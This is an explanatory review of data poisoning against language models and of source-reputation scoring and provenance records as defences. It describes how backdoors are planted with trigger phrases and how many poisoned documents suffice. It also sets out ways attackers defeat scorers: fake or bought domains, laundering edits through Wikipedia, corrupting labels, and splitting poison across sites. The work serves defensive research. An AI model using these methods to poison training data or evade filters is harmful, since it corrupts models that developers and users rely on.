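# Source reputation scoring for detecting poisoned training data, and how attackers can defeat it

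## What poisoned training data is, and why anyone scores its source

Data poisoning means placing data in a training set to change what the trained model does. Researchers were already poisoning simple classifiers in experiments in 2012. Large language models have made the problem more pressing, because their developers gather text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Developers first pretrain a model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across billions or trillions of tokens, then post-train it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. No human could read all the pretraining text, and an attacker can get pages into it without access to the developer's computers.

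In source reputation scoring, one defence against poisoning, a developer considers where each document came from as well as what it contains. A procedure or model called the scorer gives each source (a web domain, an account, an author, a device) a source score, a number indicating how far to trust data from it. The developer then drops, down-weights or inspects documents from sources with low scores.

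### A backdoor and a false belief

A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted a simple one in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase (the word "SUDO" in angle brackets), then several hundred random tokens. A model trained on enough of these documents writes normally until a prompt contains the trigger, then produces gibberish. Ordinary evaluations miss the backdoor because they do not contain the trigger.

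Poisoned data can give a model a false belief that shows up without a trigger. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) describes models trained on short texts that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus or the reverse. The researchers wrote 60 texts by hand for each pair of companies, giving reasons like reliability, safety or cost. They put 40 of them into the pretraining data and kept 20 for testing. The trained models, which had between 65 million and 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), shifted towards the favoured company on the unseen texts. Clean instruction training afterwards removed much of this effect. The smallest model kept about 40% of it, and a model with 709 million parameters kept less than 15%.

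### How little poison it takes

Researchers used to measure poison as a percentage of the training data. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang et al., 2025) found that 0.1% was enough for three of four attacks to leave measurable effects after post-training, and 0.001% was enough for the gibberish attack. Percentages make large models look safe, because an attacker would have to insert a billion tokens to poison 0.1% of a trillion-token dataset.

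Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to make models of every size they tested produce gibberish after a trigger, even though the largest model had read more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. They trained 72 models from scratch, three for each of 24 set-ups, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters and 6 to 260 billion tokens of training data. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data at random. They measured gibberish by perplexity, which is how unpredictable a text is per token; a rise of 50 after the trigger already meant visibly broken output. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every size by the end of training, but 100 documents failed at every size. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the total.

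The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the training data in the other experiments. One experiment used poisoned examples to make a half-trained model switch from English to German. Another used fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, and found that a hundredfold increase in clean data barely changed the attack's success.

The figure of 250 is not a universal threshold. Souly and colleagues tested a narrow set of behaviours, did not check whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives realistic post-training, and found that further clean training slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. Harder behaviours seem to need more poisoned examples. *SilentCall* (2026) studies backdoors that make an AI agent issue hidden tool calls, using 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model. The number of poisoned examples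 again decided the outcome, but the threshold was higher. No run with fewer than 750 installed the backdoor, whatever the amount of clean data, and success became common only from about 1,000.

The newest pretraining result fills part of the gap on post-training. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned a corpus of 100 billion tokens, trained models on it, and then used clean post-training to turn them into command-line agents. The backdoor was meant to make the agent produce a command that runs the attacker's code. At 0.1% poison, roughly half a million documents, the 4-billion-parameter agent produced the command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of prompts when the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, and on 10.5% when it was a rare string. At 2,500 documents, the rare string still worked on 1.4% of prompts, though in a single training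 run. That is a weak effect from ten times the number of documents that sufficed for gibberish, but an agent in wide use may meet the trigger many times.

### How damage grows with the amount of poison

Too few backdoor documents and nothing much happens. General damage to a model behaves differently. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, study how much worse a model gets at ordinary clean text as the poison rate ε, the poisoned fraction of the training data, grows. They define the damage as

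Δ(ε) = P_poisoned(ε) / P_clean − 1,

where P is perplexity on clean text and the two models match in everything except the poison. In their own pretraining runs the damage roughly followed a power law, Δ ≈ C·ε^a, with an exponent a that was not a whole number and that drifted with model size and training time.

The simplest theory predicts a = 2. A fully trained model sits at the bottom of a bowl-shaped loss surface. A little poison moves the bottom sideways by a distance proportional to ε, and near the bottom the loss grows with the square of the distance. Halder and colleagues prove that this generally holds whenever the loss depends smoothly on ε around a well-defined optimum, so a fractional exponent means something in the set-up is not smooth.

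Their candidate is heavy-tailed data, in which rare, extreme examples carry much of the signal. Suppose a learner caps the influence of any example at a level τ. This discards some signal, causing an error that shrinks like τ^(−β) as the cap rises. But a higher cap also gives each poisoned example more influence, causing an error that grows like ε·τ^γ. The two errors balance at τ ∝ ε^(−1/(β+γ)). Damage is proportional to the square of the error, so it grows as ε^(2β/(β+γ)), with an exponent below 2.

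They then solve a specific regression model, in which the chance that an example is larger than t falls as t^(−q). With ample data for every dimension, the damage grows as ε^(2−2/q). When data and dimensions grow in fixed proportion, it grows as ε^(q/(q+2)). If q = 2 and a filter removes 99% of the poison, the damage falls by a factor of 100 with ample data but only by a factor of 10 in the proportional case. Under the smooth theory, it would fall by a factor of 10,000.

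These exact results hold for a stylised model. The link to real language models depends on hypotheses that Halder and colleagues leave open, and they did not measure whether any backdoor works. For defenders, the theory supports one narrow warning, that removing most of the poison may not remove most of the damage.

### Why reading the text is not enough

The obvious defence is to read the documents, or have a classifier read them, but this has a much better chance of catching text that looks broken than a plausible false statement. A sentence claiming that one carmaker's engines outlast another's has the same form whether an honest reviewer or an attacker wrote it, and it may even be true. When Graf and colleagues ran planted texts through an automatic rewriting step, the gibberish attack lost its signal, but about two-thirds of the false-preference claims came through. In their simulation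 of comments planted in web pages, quality filters passed the planted comments at about the same rate as genuine ones.

Backdoors can also hide in ordinary prose. Hu and colleagues compared poison that imitates a chat between user and agent with poison that states the backdoor rule in free text, for instance in a note about a routine software fix. The free-text version has no chat formatting for a filter to catch, and it was also far stronger, at 92.7% against 3.2% for the largest model with the file-path trigger. They conclude that such documents leave little signal for filters that look for known patterns or anomalies. They infer this from the form of the text and did not test a filter, but it is hard to see what pattern a filter could match.

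Searching training data for the target behaviour also fails against indirect poisoning, because the behaviour never appears there. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) used this approach to teach models a secret response to a secret prompt. They computed the secret's gradient, meaning the direction in which training on it would move the model's parameters, and then searched for other text whose gradient points in nearly the same direction. This worked in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters with less than 0.005% of the training tokens poisoned. They designed the method for dataset owners, who could use the secret to show that somebody had trained on their data. An attacker could use the same method, but would have to know the target's architecture and its tokenizer (the component that cuts text into tokens) and pay to train a model first.

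A search for the planted behaviour would find nothing in such a corpus. However, Bouaziz and colleagues' crafted texts read as word salad, and an off-the-shelf quality classifier rated every one of them as low quality. Hu and colleagues' documents state the rule openly, which gives a text filter something to detect if its designers know which rule to look for. An attack that hid the behaviour and also read well would give a filter much less to detect, but neither team has shown one.

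### The bet behind source scores

Source scoring looks at where text was published because attackers can easily write poisoned text but find it harder to publish it where a crawler will collect it and a developer will keep it. Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the 250-document study, makes a similar point in its account of the work. It says attackers were already limited mainly by whether they could get data they control into the training set, since anyone who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make that page longer.

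If an attacker controls some sources but not most, the poisoned documents should cluster by source. Source scores can help when π_s, the share of documents from source s that are poisoned, is high for a few sources and near zero for the rest. If π_s were the same for every source, even a perfect record of each document's origin would give no reason to drop one document rather than another.

Suppose an attacker plants 250 poisoned documents. If all of them are on five small domains that contain nothing else, the developer can remove those domains without losing any legitimate documents. If each is on a different domain, alongside a thousand legitimate pages, the attack on the model is the same, but removing the domains also removes 250,000 legitimate pages.

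Clustering is an assumption about attackers, not a measured property of the web. The training experiments above do not test it, because the researchers mixed the poison into the data and did not filter by source. Hu and colleagues do argue that developers should treat the provenance of a pretraining corpus (where each piece came from and what was done to it) as part of an agent's security. They also warn that with so little poison, a filter needs near-perfect recall, meaning it must catch almost every poisoned item.

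### Four properties that people run together

Much confusion comes from using one score to answer several questions about a source: whether its text is well formed and useful to train on (quality), whether its claims tend to be true (credibility), and who controls it (identity). Whether a source is poisoned is a separate question, which depends on whether somebody placed data there intending to change a model.

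A source's quality, credibility, ownership and reputation often don't show whether it contains poisoned text. A hobby forum full of spelling mistakes is low in quality but not poisoned. A crank who sincerely publishes false medical claims is not credible, but he isn't poisoning data either. A developer may know which company owns a site without knowing whether the company planted text on it. An encyclopaedia can deserve its good reputation and still contain a hostile edit when a crawler copies it. Labels for quality and credibility are much easier to find than labels for poison, so builders of scorers are tempted to use them as substitutes. A score built on them may measure quality or credibility well but still miss an attacker who writes carefully.

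### One document on its way into a model

Suppose a crawler fetches a guide to setting up a home router from a small hobbyist site. An extraction tool strips out the menus and layout, leaving plain text. The developer's provenance record should hold the page's address, the time of the fetch, a fingerprint of the text and each processing step since then. The scorer looks up the domain and may use the site's track record (the observed history of good and bad data from that source), the sites that link to it, or its resemblance to sources people have already labelled.

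A filter uses the score, say 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, to decide whether to keep the page, keep it at reduced weight, or send it to a person for review. If the page is kept, it goes into the training mixture. If it later turns out to be bad, undoing its effect on pretraining may mean training the model again from the start.

Current practice scores sources only crudely. Graf and colleagues reproduced the filters behind Dolma 3, an open pretraining corpus. Those filters first apply blocklists of web addresses, then judge the text by its length, repetition, language, and quality as estimated by a classifier. A blocklist gives each source one of only two scores, so any finer source scoring has to be added.

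An attacker can work against this chain from four positions, and each undermines a different assumption.

The most direct method is to create new sources. The attacker registers new domains or accounts, perhaps enough to make one party look like many. These Sybil identities break the assumption that separate sources are independent. But they start with no history, so a cautious scorer can make them wait before trusting them.

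Instead of waiting to build a reputation, an attacker can buy a source that already has one. The source's score still reflects the previous owner's record. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed that this is practical for datasets distributed as lists of web addresses. As Graf and colleagues recount, an attacker can buy addresses that a dataset still points to.

Writing into someone else's source costs even less, and it breaks the assumption that a source's owner wrote its text. Wikipedia is the standard example. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini's team that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, which would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, an earlier open corpus. The hostile text then takes on Wikipedia's score, a process known as laundering.

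In the last position, the attacker works outside the corpus. A supervised scorer learns from sources that people or lists have already labelled, and an attacker who can influence those labels does not have to disguise any document. The attacker might get a hostile site onto a list of reputable ones, or an honest site onto a blocklist. The scorer will then learn the wrong label and may apply it to every source that resembles the mislabelled one.

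## Provenance records: tying each document to a source

A source score is only as reliable as the record linking a document to its source. If the router guide enters the corpus with the wrong address, the scorer rates the wrong source. Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 95 publications in *Tracing the Data Trail* and noted that developers usually store provenance as metadata. The part of provenance that covers the datasets, filters and rewriting steps a document passed through is often called lineage.

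### What each field can prove

The address in the router guide's record shows which server answered the crawler, if the crawler used an encrypted connection and checked the site's certificate. It doesn't show who wrote the guide, and a server can send crawlers one page and human visitors another. An account name or device identifier is more specific, but it only proves that somebody had the password or the device's key. The developer can rely on the fetch time because it comes from the crawler's own clock, but the publication date on the page is only the publisher's claim.

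The fingerprint is normally a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the text so that nobody can feasibly find a second text with the same string. If the hash still matches, the text hasn't changed since the hash was computed. Even a harmless correction breaks the match. In *OriginBlame*, Xue (2026) built a tool that tracks who wrote each training record, then simulated routine maintenance by editing 10% of the lines, deleting 5% and adding 5% new ones. Exact hashes relinked 85–87% of the lines. Matching the rest by similarity of meaning raised the total to 96–98%, but a line matched this way inherits the old line's source, so a line with a small hostile edit might still be attributed to the original source.

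A developer can repeat a document's listed processing steps and compare the results, but this works only if the steps give the same output each time. *RefinedGAW* (2026), a corpus of German academic web pages, warns that text recognition on the same PDF can produce different text on different runs, so a mismatched hash doesn't necessarily mean tampering.

A hash on its own doesn't identify a file's publisher, so an attacker who swaps the file can swap its hash too. To make such a swap detectable, the publisher signs the hash with a secret key. Anyone can check this digital signature with the matching public key, and a certificate from a recognised authority states who holds the key. RAND's *Data Provenance* guide lists hashes, signatures and certificates among the ways to check that a document is authentic and intact. But an authentic, intact document can still be poisoned, because an attacker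 can produce a valid signature by signing poisoned text with their own key.

### VAMP, a system built on signatures

*Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (Stokes, England and Kane) describes VAMP, an early Microsoft design adapted from a system for authenticating photos and video. Whoever creates a dataset writes a manifest, a small file containing the dataset's identifier, the location of the master copy, hashes of the data and labels, and pointers to the manifests of any datasets it derives from. For a large dataset, the manifest can hold one hash per chunk, so the developer can check each chunk as it is loaded for training.

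The creator signs the manifest and either embeds it in the dataset or uploads it to the VAMP service. If the manifest is uploaded, the service also writes it or its hash to a public ledger. The ledger preserves the order of publication even if a dishonest signer sets their clock wrong. Before training, the developer checks the signature and recomputes the hashes. After training, they can issue a manifest for the model that points back to its datasets, and anyone with access to the manifests can follow the pointers to the origin.

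VAMP detects tampering that happens after signing, such as an insider editing the training file or an attacker altering the data as it crosses a network. The same checks cover the training software and the finished model. Stokes and colleagues point out that statistical poison detectors both miss poison and raise false alarms. A hash comparison makes almost no errors of either kind, but it only shows whether the data has changed since it was signed. If a dataset creator unwittingly crawls 250 poisoned pages and signs the dataset, every check passes. Stokes and colleagues implemented VAMP as a web service but did not report testing it against poisoning attacks.

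More recent work extends the guarantee from the files to the training run. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters so that anyone can rerun any single training step on ordinary hardware and get bit-for-bit identical results. If enough volunteers check enough steps, they can establish that the developer trained on the declared data and nothing else. This would expose a developer who slipped in undisclosed documents to plant a backdoor. Training this way was roughly five times slower than with standard software. The audit also would not detect poison in the declared data, because rerunning the steps would reproduce the poison's effect.

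### Which unit should get the score

A single record can list several possible sources for a document: the page, the subdomain (as in blog.example.com), the registered domain (example.com), the author, the account, the device, or the vendor who sold the data. Which of these is treated as the source affects what the scorer can detect.

Suppose a blogging platform hosts 100,000 pages on one domain. One blogger wrote 40 of them and poisoned 30 of those. The poisoned share is 0.03% for the platform and 75% for the blogger. A reviewer who reads 20 random pages from the platform has about a 0.6% chance of finding any poison, while one who reads 20 of the blogger's pages should find about 15 poisoned ones. Dropping the whole domain would also remove 99,970 clean pages.

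Narrowly defined sources have too little data to score. If each page is its own source, no source has a track record. Treating each author as a source is often not much better. Someone who poisons one page in four has a 42% chance of showing three clean pages in a row, so three clean pages are weak evidence that an author is trustworthy.

Ostendorff (2026), in *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*, measured how much a site's pages have in common. He ran ten text classifiers, mostly quality filters, over 3 million pages from about 530,000 hosts, where a host is a full web name including any subdomain. Between 43% and 62% of the variation in scores lay between hosts, and the rest lay between pages on the same host. If r is the share between hosts, the reliability of an average over m pages is

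m·r / (1 + (m − 1)·r).

With r = 0.5, that comes to 0.5 for one page, 0.75 for three, 0.83 for five and 0.95 for twenty. In a direct check, the quality of three sampled pages had a rank correlation of 0.53 with the quality of the host's other pages, and sampling more than 15 to 20 pages added little.

This is encouraging for scoring quality by host, but much less so for detecting poison. Quality tends to be consistent across a site because the same people write and edit it, whereas an attacker can put one bad page among thousands of good ones. In the platform example, a sample of twenty pages would give a good estimate of average quality but would almost certainly miss the poison.

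Blogging platforms and shared hosting make the registered domain an especially poor unit to score, because one domain can hold thousands of unrelated users. Where each user has a subdomain, the scorer can use that instead. Software often finds the registered domain with the Public Suffix List, a community-maintained list of name endings under which separate parties can hold names. The list includes some platforms, such as github.io, so each user's site there counts separately. Other platforms put the username in the path, as in example.com/alice, so the scorer needs a rule for each platform. Scoring the server's IP address is even worse, because hosting companies often put many unrelated customers on one machine.

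Scoring authors is harder when documents have several authors. Xue's data came from 219,555 Chinese Wikipedia pages with 482,543 contributors. In a sample of 10,000 pages, one maintenance bot had contributed to 7,953, so a low score for the bot would count against most of the encyclopaedia. Records of who wrote each line help where they exist. Xue found that deleting whole files to remove Linus Torvalds's contributions from 1,000 Linux source files would delete nine times as many lines as necessary.

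Accounts are easy to score, but attackers can easily create new ones. Device identifiers suit sensor networks, where the hardware is fixed and its owner is known. A buyer may learn only the vendor's name, which covers everything that vendor bought or scraped. Domains can change owners, so a score should include a date. A data pipeline should keep every field and score sources at more than one level, relying on the domain when an author is new and on the author once there are enough documents to judge. This requires every processing step to preserve the fields.

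### Where the trail breaks

Provenance records often don't tie each document to a source. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) calls the provenance of pretraining data "complex, layered, and opaque", and post-training data has similar problems. According to *OpenDataArena* (2025), most new open post-training datasets rework existing ones. In *Tracing the Roots*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to read the documentation of 83 popular datasets, then the documentation of the datasets those came from, and so on. They found 430 datasets joined by 971 links, most of which nobody had recorded systematically.

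Missing links between datasets can hide contamination and duplication. Li and colleagues found that a dataset called Caco-1.3M contained 38% of the questions from Omni-Math, a mathematics test. Its makers had not included the test, but the questions came in through upstream datasets. Poisoned data could enter the same way, though Li and colleagues did not look for any. Another collection, open-instruct-v1, had a redundancy rate of 46% because it included both a dataset and a larger dataset containing it. A scorer that treated those two as independent sources would count the same evidence twice.

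Deduplication deliberately discards all but one source for a duplicated document. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open language model, describes cutting 38.7 billion web documents to 9.7 billion. Where near-identical documents appeared on several domains, the pipeline kept the one with the latest crawl date. If a careful site published the router guide in 2019 and a scraper site copied it in 2024, the scraper's copy may survive, and the guide then gets the scraper's score. Hostile text gets a better score than it deserves if a reputable site later copies it and that copy is the one kept.

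Some developers keep part of the information that deduplication discards. *LLM360 K2* (2025) stores the number of duplicates found for each document, and *xGen-small Technical Report* (2025) describes counting the domains on which a text appeared. These counts help identify widely copied text, but a source scorer needs the list of addresses where each text appeared.

Synthetic rewriting breaks the link between a text and its author, because a language model's paraphrase of a web page doesn't match the hash of the original. *IndustryLLM* (2026), which covers a model for industrial procurement, states that its dataset metadata do not show whether a rewritten record replaces its original or is kept alongside it. Graf and colleagues found that planted claims often survive rewriting, so a planted claim can enter the training data without a record of where it came from.

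Even when a dataset is well documented, its author metadata can be lost in the last step before training. Xue notes that two common tools, Datatrove and Megatron-LM, discard this metadata when they convert documents into tokens and pack them together. Keeping it slowed processing of the Wikipedia data by 1–4% in one framework and 2–19% in another. That slowdown is tolerable, but developers have to keep the metadata from the start, because Xue's tool cannot reconstruct records for an existing dataset.

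### What large corpora record today

*CORTEX* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares its pipeline with those used to build four well-known web corpora: FineWeb, DCLM, C4 and Nemotron-CC. None of the four extracts structured metadata such as a page's publication date. The comparison covers details inside the page, so these corpora may still keep its web address. The xGen-small pipeline keeps a basic record of each document's address, crawl time, language and hash. *RefinedGAW* provides more, publishing an index of addresses, crawls and versions instead of the text itself. Users who fetch a document can compare its hash with the one in the index.

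A web address and a crawl time are enough to score domains, and sometimes subdomains, but usually not authors. Developers who keep only a corpus's plain text lose the address and the crawl time too. *MAPLE* (2026), which studied whether metadata help models answer questions about particular countries, notes that web addresses encode the country and the news outlet, and that reducing pages to plain text removes both.

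### Weighting examples by trust

When the provenance record survives, a developer can use it to give doubtful data less influence. Murphy, Roedig and colleagues tested this on two small, conventional models in *Towards Trust-based Data Weighting in Machine Learning* (2023). One predicted California house prices from location and income. The other predicted bank customers' jobs from their age, marital status, education and balance. Each model was trained on 80% of its data and tested on the rest.

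The researchers marked between 10% and 90% of the training records as suspect. In the housing data, each suspect record's location had a 50% chance of being moved two degrees north. In the bank data, suspect records got a random job. The researchers compared three ways of training: treating all records alike, dropping the suspect ones, and keeping the suspect ones but giving them a trust score of 1 and the others a score of 10.

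With no poison, the housing model scored 0.824 on R², a measure of fit where 1 is perfect, and the bank model was right 41.12% of the time. Treating all records alike worked less well as the poison increased. Dropping the suspect records also hurt because it left less data to learn from, though the loss was negligible when there were few of them. Trust weighting generally did best on the bank data and could beat dropping on the housing data. Murphy and colleagues explain that the altered records still contained useful information in their other fields. In the housing test, about half the suspect records had not been altered, so dropping them also threw away good data.

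The gains are modest, with the plotted bank results all between about 39% and 41.5%. More importantly, Murphy and colleagues assigned the trust scores from their own knowledge of which records they might have altered. They showed that a good score can be useful, but did not test whether a real provenance record could produce one. Their poison was also mostly noise, which pulls a model in many directions, so its effects partly cancel out. Backdoor examples all teach the same rule, and the Cork experiment did not test whether cutting their weight to a tenth would stop a model from learning it.

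## Scores from a source's past behaviour

A source with a long record of clean data seems safer than one with a short or mixed record. Online marketplaces scored sellers on their past behaviour long before developers worried about poisoned language models.

### Counting good and bad observations

Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, gave a simple formula for turning such a record into a score. If a source has r good observations and s bad ones, its score is

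(r + 1) / (r + s + 2).

A beta reputation score is the expected chance that a source's next observation will be good, assuming that every possible rate of good behaviour was equally likely before any evidence arrived. It is named after the beta distribution, the curve that shows how likely each rate is given the counts of good and bad observations. A source with no history scores 0.5. One good observation raises the score to 0.67, and seven good with one bad give 0.8. A scorer should store both counts as well as the score, because one good and one bad observation give the same 0.5 as a hundred of each.

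Suppose reviewers have checked 98 documents from a site and found nothing wrong. Its score is 99/100, or 0.99. If the site then publishes five poisoned documents and the reviewers catch them all, its score falls to 99/105, about 0.94. That is still higher than the score of an honest site with a dozen clean documents and no bad ones. If the developer drops sources that score below 0.5, the site is dropped only after reviewers catch its 99th poisoned document.

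Fraudsters had already used good reputations to deceive people. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, gained by making honest sales and rating each other favourably.

As ElSalamouny et al. (2009) point out, the beta model assumes that each party has a fixed probability of behaving well. Under that assumption, more observations always improve the estimate. The formula fails against an attacker who behaves well until the score is high enough and then starts misbehaving, because the probability changes and the record describes only the earlier one.

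Jøsang and Ismail also let observations carry different weights, so that a seller cannot build a reputation on trivial sales. A data scorer could likewise give less weight to short or copied pages. If the site's 98 clean documents were trivial and counted for 0.1 each, its score would be 0.92 before the attack and 0.64 after five full-weight bad observations. The developer would need to decide which clean pages are trivial, and an attacker can write longer pages to avoid the lower weight.

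### Forgetting old behaviour

The scorer can also give older observations less weight. Each time a new observation arrives, the scorer multiplies the existing r and s by a forgetting factor λ between 0 and 1, then adds the new observation. All observations count equally when λ = 1, and only the latest counts when λ = 0. The table shows the results for the same site with three values of λ.

| λ | After 98 good | After 1 bad | After 5 bad | Bad in a row needed to fall below 0.5 |
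|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.990 | 0.980 | 0.943 | 99 |
| 0.99 | 0.985 | 0.969 | 0.911 | 49 |
| 0.9 | 0.917 | 0.833 | 0.575 | 7 |

Faster forgetting exposes the attacker much sooner, but it also lowers honest sources' scores. Jøsang and Ismail show that λ limits the score a source can reach. On the 0-to-1 scale, the maximum is (2 − λ)/(3 − 2λ), which is 0.917 for λ = 0.9, however many clean documents the source publishes. A developer who requires 0.95 would therefore reject every source. Reviewers' mistakes also have a larger effect. One false alarm lowers the honest site's score by 0.08 with λ = 0.9, compared with 0.01 with no forgetting.

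Bad behaviour also counts for less over time. With λ = 0.9, an attacker whose score has dropped to 0.575 can get back to 0.9 by publishing 29 clean documents. A scorer could avoid this by forgetting good observations faster than bad ones, but false alarms would then lower honest sources' scores for longer.

Forgetting also changes a site's score only between decisions. If 250 poisoned documents arrive in a single crawl, the developer scores all of them on the site's record from before the crawl. After 98 clean documents, the site's score is at least 0.917 under every setting in the table.

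### Who reports that a document was bad

A developer gets no report when a poisoned document enters a corpus, whereas an eBay buyer who receives a fake can leave bad feedback. A person or a classifier could check a sample, but a plausible false claim would pass and count in the source's favour. The alternative is to examine how a source's data affects a model.

Reject on Negative Impact (RONI), an older method first proposed for spam filters, trains a model with and without a single example and rejects the example if it makes the model worse. One example among thousands usually has too small an effect to measure. *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models* (Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues, 2017) applies the test to all the data from one source at once. It considers a network of sensors in which an attacker controls some devices and reliable provenance records show which device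 sent each reading. Grouping the data by device makes the poison's effect easier to measure and requires one retraining per device instead of one per reading.

When the developer has a set of examples known to be clean, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Group the untrusted training data by device.
2. Train one model on all the untrusted data and another on everything except one device's data.
3. Test both models on the trusted examples.
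4. If the model without the device is more accurate, remove that device's data for good.
5. Repeat for the next device.

Without a trusted set, the developer has to test on data that may contain poison. Baracaldo and colleagues therefore put half of each device's data into the training set and half into an evaluation set. When they test a device, they leave its data out of both sets.

A small simulation by Baracaldo and colleagues shows why a suspect source should be removed from the evaluation set as well as the training set. They generated 200 honest points whose two classes meet at x = 0, then added poisoned points at x = 1 and x = 10 with the wrong label. A model trained on the mixture put the boundary at 2.84. Removing the poison from training alone moved the boundary to −0.20, close to the true value, yet measured accuracy fell from 82% to 78%. The poisoned points at x = 1 were still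 in the evaluation set, so the better model was marked wrong for classifying them correctly. When the source was removed from the evaluation set too, accuracy rose to 93% and the test correctly identified the source as poisoned. This requires provenance data showing which evaluation points came from the suspect source.

### How well the leave-one-out test worked

The main experiments used the version with a trusted set. The models were support vector machines, a simple kind of classifier, and the data had two features and two classes. Compromised devices sent only poison and honest devices sent only clean data, which is the easiest case for any score based on sources. Baracaldo and colleagues did train models on the filtered data and tested them on 5,000 clean points. These are the average accuracies, in per cent, with 50 data points per device:

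| Devices compromised | Clean data only | No filter | Filter by device | Filter by example (RONI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 93.06 | 85.79 | 83.43 | 89.04 |
| 20% | 92.98 | 62.09 | 72.84 | 65.91 |
| 30% | 92.64 | 50.15 | 73.02 | 50.62 |
| 40% | 92.70 | 50.00 | 73.84 | 50.00 |
| 50% | 92.47 | 50.00 | 83.25 | 50.00 |
| 60% | 92.38 | 50.00 | 72.79 | 50.00 |
| 70% | 91.36 | 50.00 | 56.29 | 50.00 |

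An accuracy of 50% is no better than guessing. From 20% upwards, filtering by device recovered much of the lost accuracy, but accuracy stayed well below that of the model trained on only clean data. The result at 50% doesn't fit the neighbouring results and may be noise. In a separate run with 100 points per device, Baracaldo and colleagues report no gain once half the devices were compromised.

With 10% of devices compromised, the filter did worse than no filter (83.4% against 85.8%). The likely reason is that it drops a device whenever accuracy improves even slightly without it, so chance differences can remove honest devices. Dropping an honest device removes 50 good examples, and when there is little poison to find, such losses can outweigh the benefit. This is worrying for web data, where the poisoned share is probably far below 10%.

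The test also needs a lot of trusted data. In an experiment with 1,000 training points and 200 poisoned ones, it needed at least 120 trusted points to do better than no defence, and about 280 to detect the poison almost perfectly. In another experiment, with images of handwritten digits and a different attack, 150 trusted points were enough.

The 2017 experiments assumed that compromised devices act independently. Baracaldo and colleagues studied collusion in a follow-up, *Detecting Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning in IoT Environments*, but only for the version without a trusted set. In their simulation, device A shifts the decision boundary far from its true position, while device B adds falsely labelled points between the true boundary and the shifted one. Removing A moves the boundary back, so B's points in the evaluation set count as errors. Accuracy falls from 89% to 78%, which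 makes A look honest. B can also place points that make an honest device look poisoned.

B's data still looks suspicious when B is checked, so the follow-up recommends re-checking the other devices after each removal. With k devices, this raises the number of retrainings from roughly k to roughly k². To address the weak removal rule, the follow-up first measures how much accuracy changes when clean data is added or removed, then removes only devices whose effect is unusually large. With 300 trusted points, this improved the final model even when 70% of devices were compromised. Without a trusted set, filtering stopped helping once poison reached 25% of the data.

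### Why developers cannot retrain for every website

Ostendorff's sample of the web had about 530,000 hosts. Testing each host by leaving it out would take about 530,000 training runs, and re-checking after each removal could raise the total towards 280 billion. By comparison, Souly and colleagues trained 72 models in their whole pretraining study. For networks with many devices, the follow-up suggests training on 10 to 20 randomly chosen devices, with and without the device being tested. This makes each run smaller, but every source still needs several runs.

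Baracaldo and colleagues studied attackers who want to reduce accuracy. Even with unlimited computing power, the test would not reliably detect backdoors, because removing a backdoor's source barely changes accuracy on a trusted set that lacks the trigger, and the developer doesn't know what trigger to add.

An attacker can also avoid detection by splitting the poison across sites. Suppose 250 documents are enough to install a backdoor and an attacker plants 250 on each of two sites. Removing either site leaves 250 on the other, so the backdoor still works and both sites look innocent. If the attacker instead spreads 250 documents over 50 sites, a test that adds one site to 20 random ones will rarely include enough poison to install a backdoor.

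### Working back from a successful attack

Poison traceback starts only after somebody has seen the model misbehave. The developer then has an input that triggers the attack and can look for the training data responsible. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) introduced an early traceback system for classifiers.

They estimated how each training example had affected the model's final layer and used this to sort the examples into two clusters. They then made the model "unlearn" one cluster by training it further to remove its confidence on those examples while preserving its answers on the rest. If the model was at least as confident in the attacker's answer as before, the cluster was benign and they discarded it. They split the remaining examples and repeated the test until they could discard nothing more.

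In one image test, the model's loss on the attacker's chosen answer was 0.09 before unlearning, 0.02 after unlearning an innocent cluster, and 6.91 after unlearning a poisoned one. A higher loss means the model gives that answer a lower probability. Across nine combinations of attack and dataset, covering images and malware, at least 98.4% of the examples the system flagged were poisoned, and it found at least 96.8% of the poisoned examples. A run took between two minutes and three and a half hours on one graphics card. In one test, an attacker added filler examples to blur the clusters. The share of flagged examples that were poisoned fell from 99.8% to 94.1%, but the attack's success rate also fell, to 21%.

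The backdoor tests on images used 10% poison, thousands of times the share that worked against language models in Souly and colleagues' experiments. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) also reports that this method and a related one perform worse when the training data is unbalanced, as web data is.

Traceback can be used to score sources once a provenance record links each flagged example to its origin. *UTrace* (Rose, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) ranks the data owners directly. It compares the direction in which the attack example would push the model's parameters with the direction in which each owner's examples push them, and gives a high responsibility score to owners whose data pushes the same way. The score uses only each owner's most relevant examples, because averaging over all of them would hide a little poison in a large clean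 dataset.

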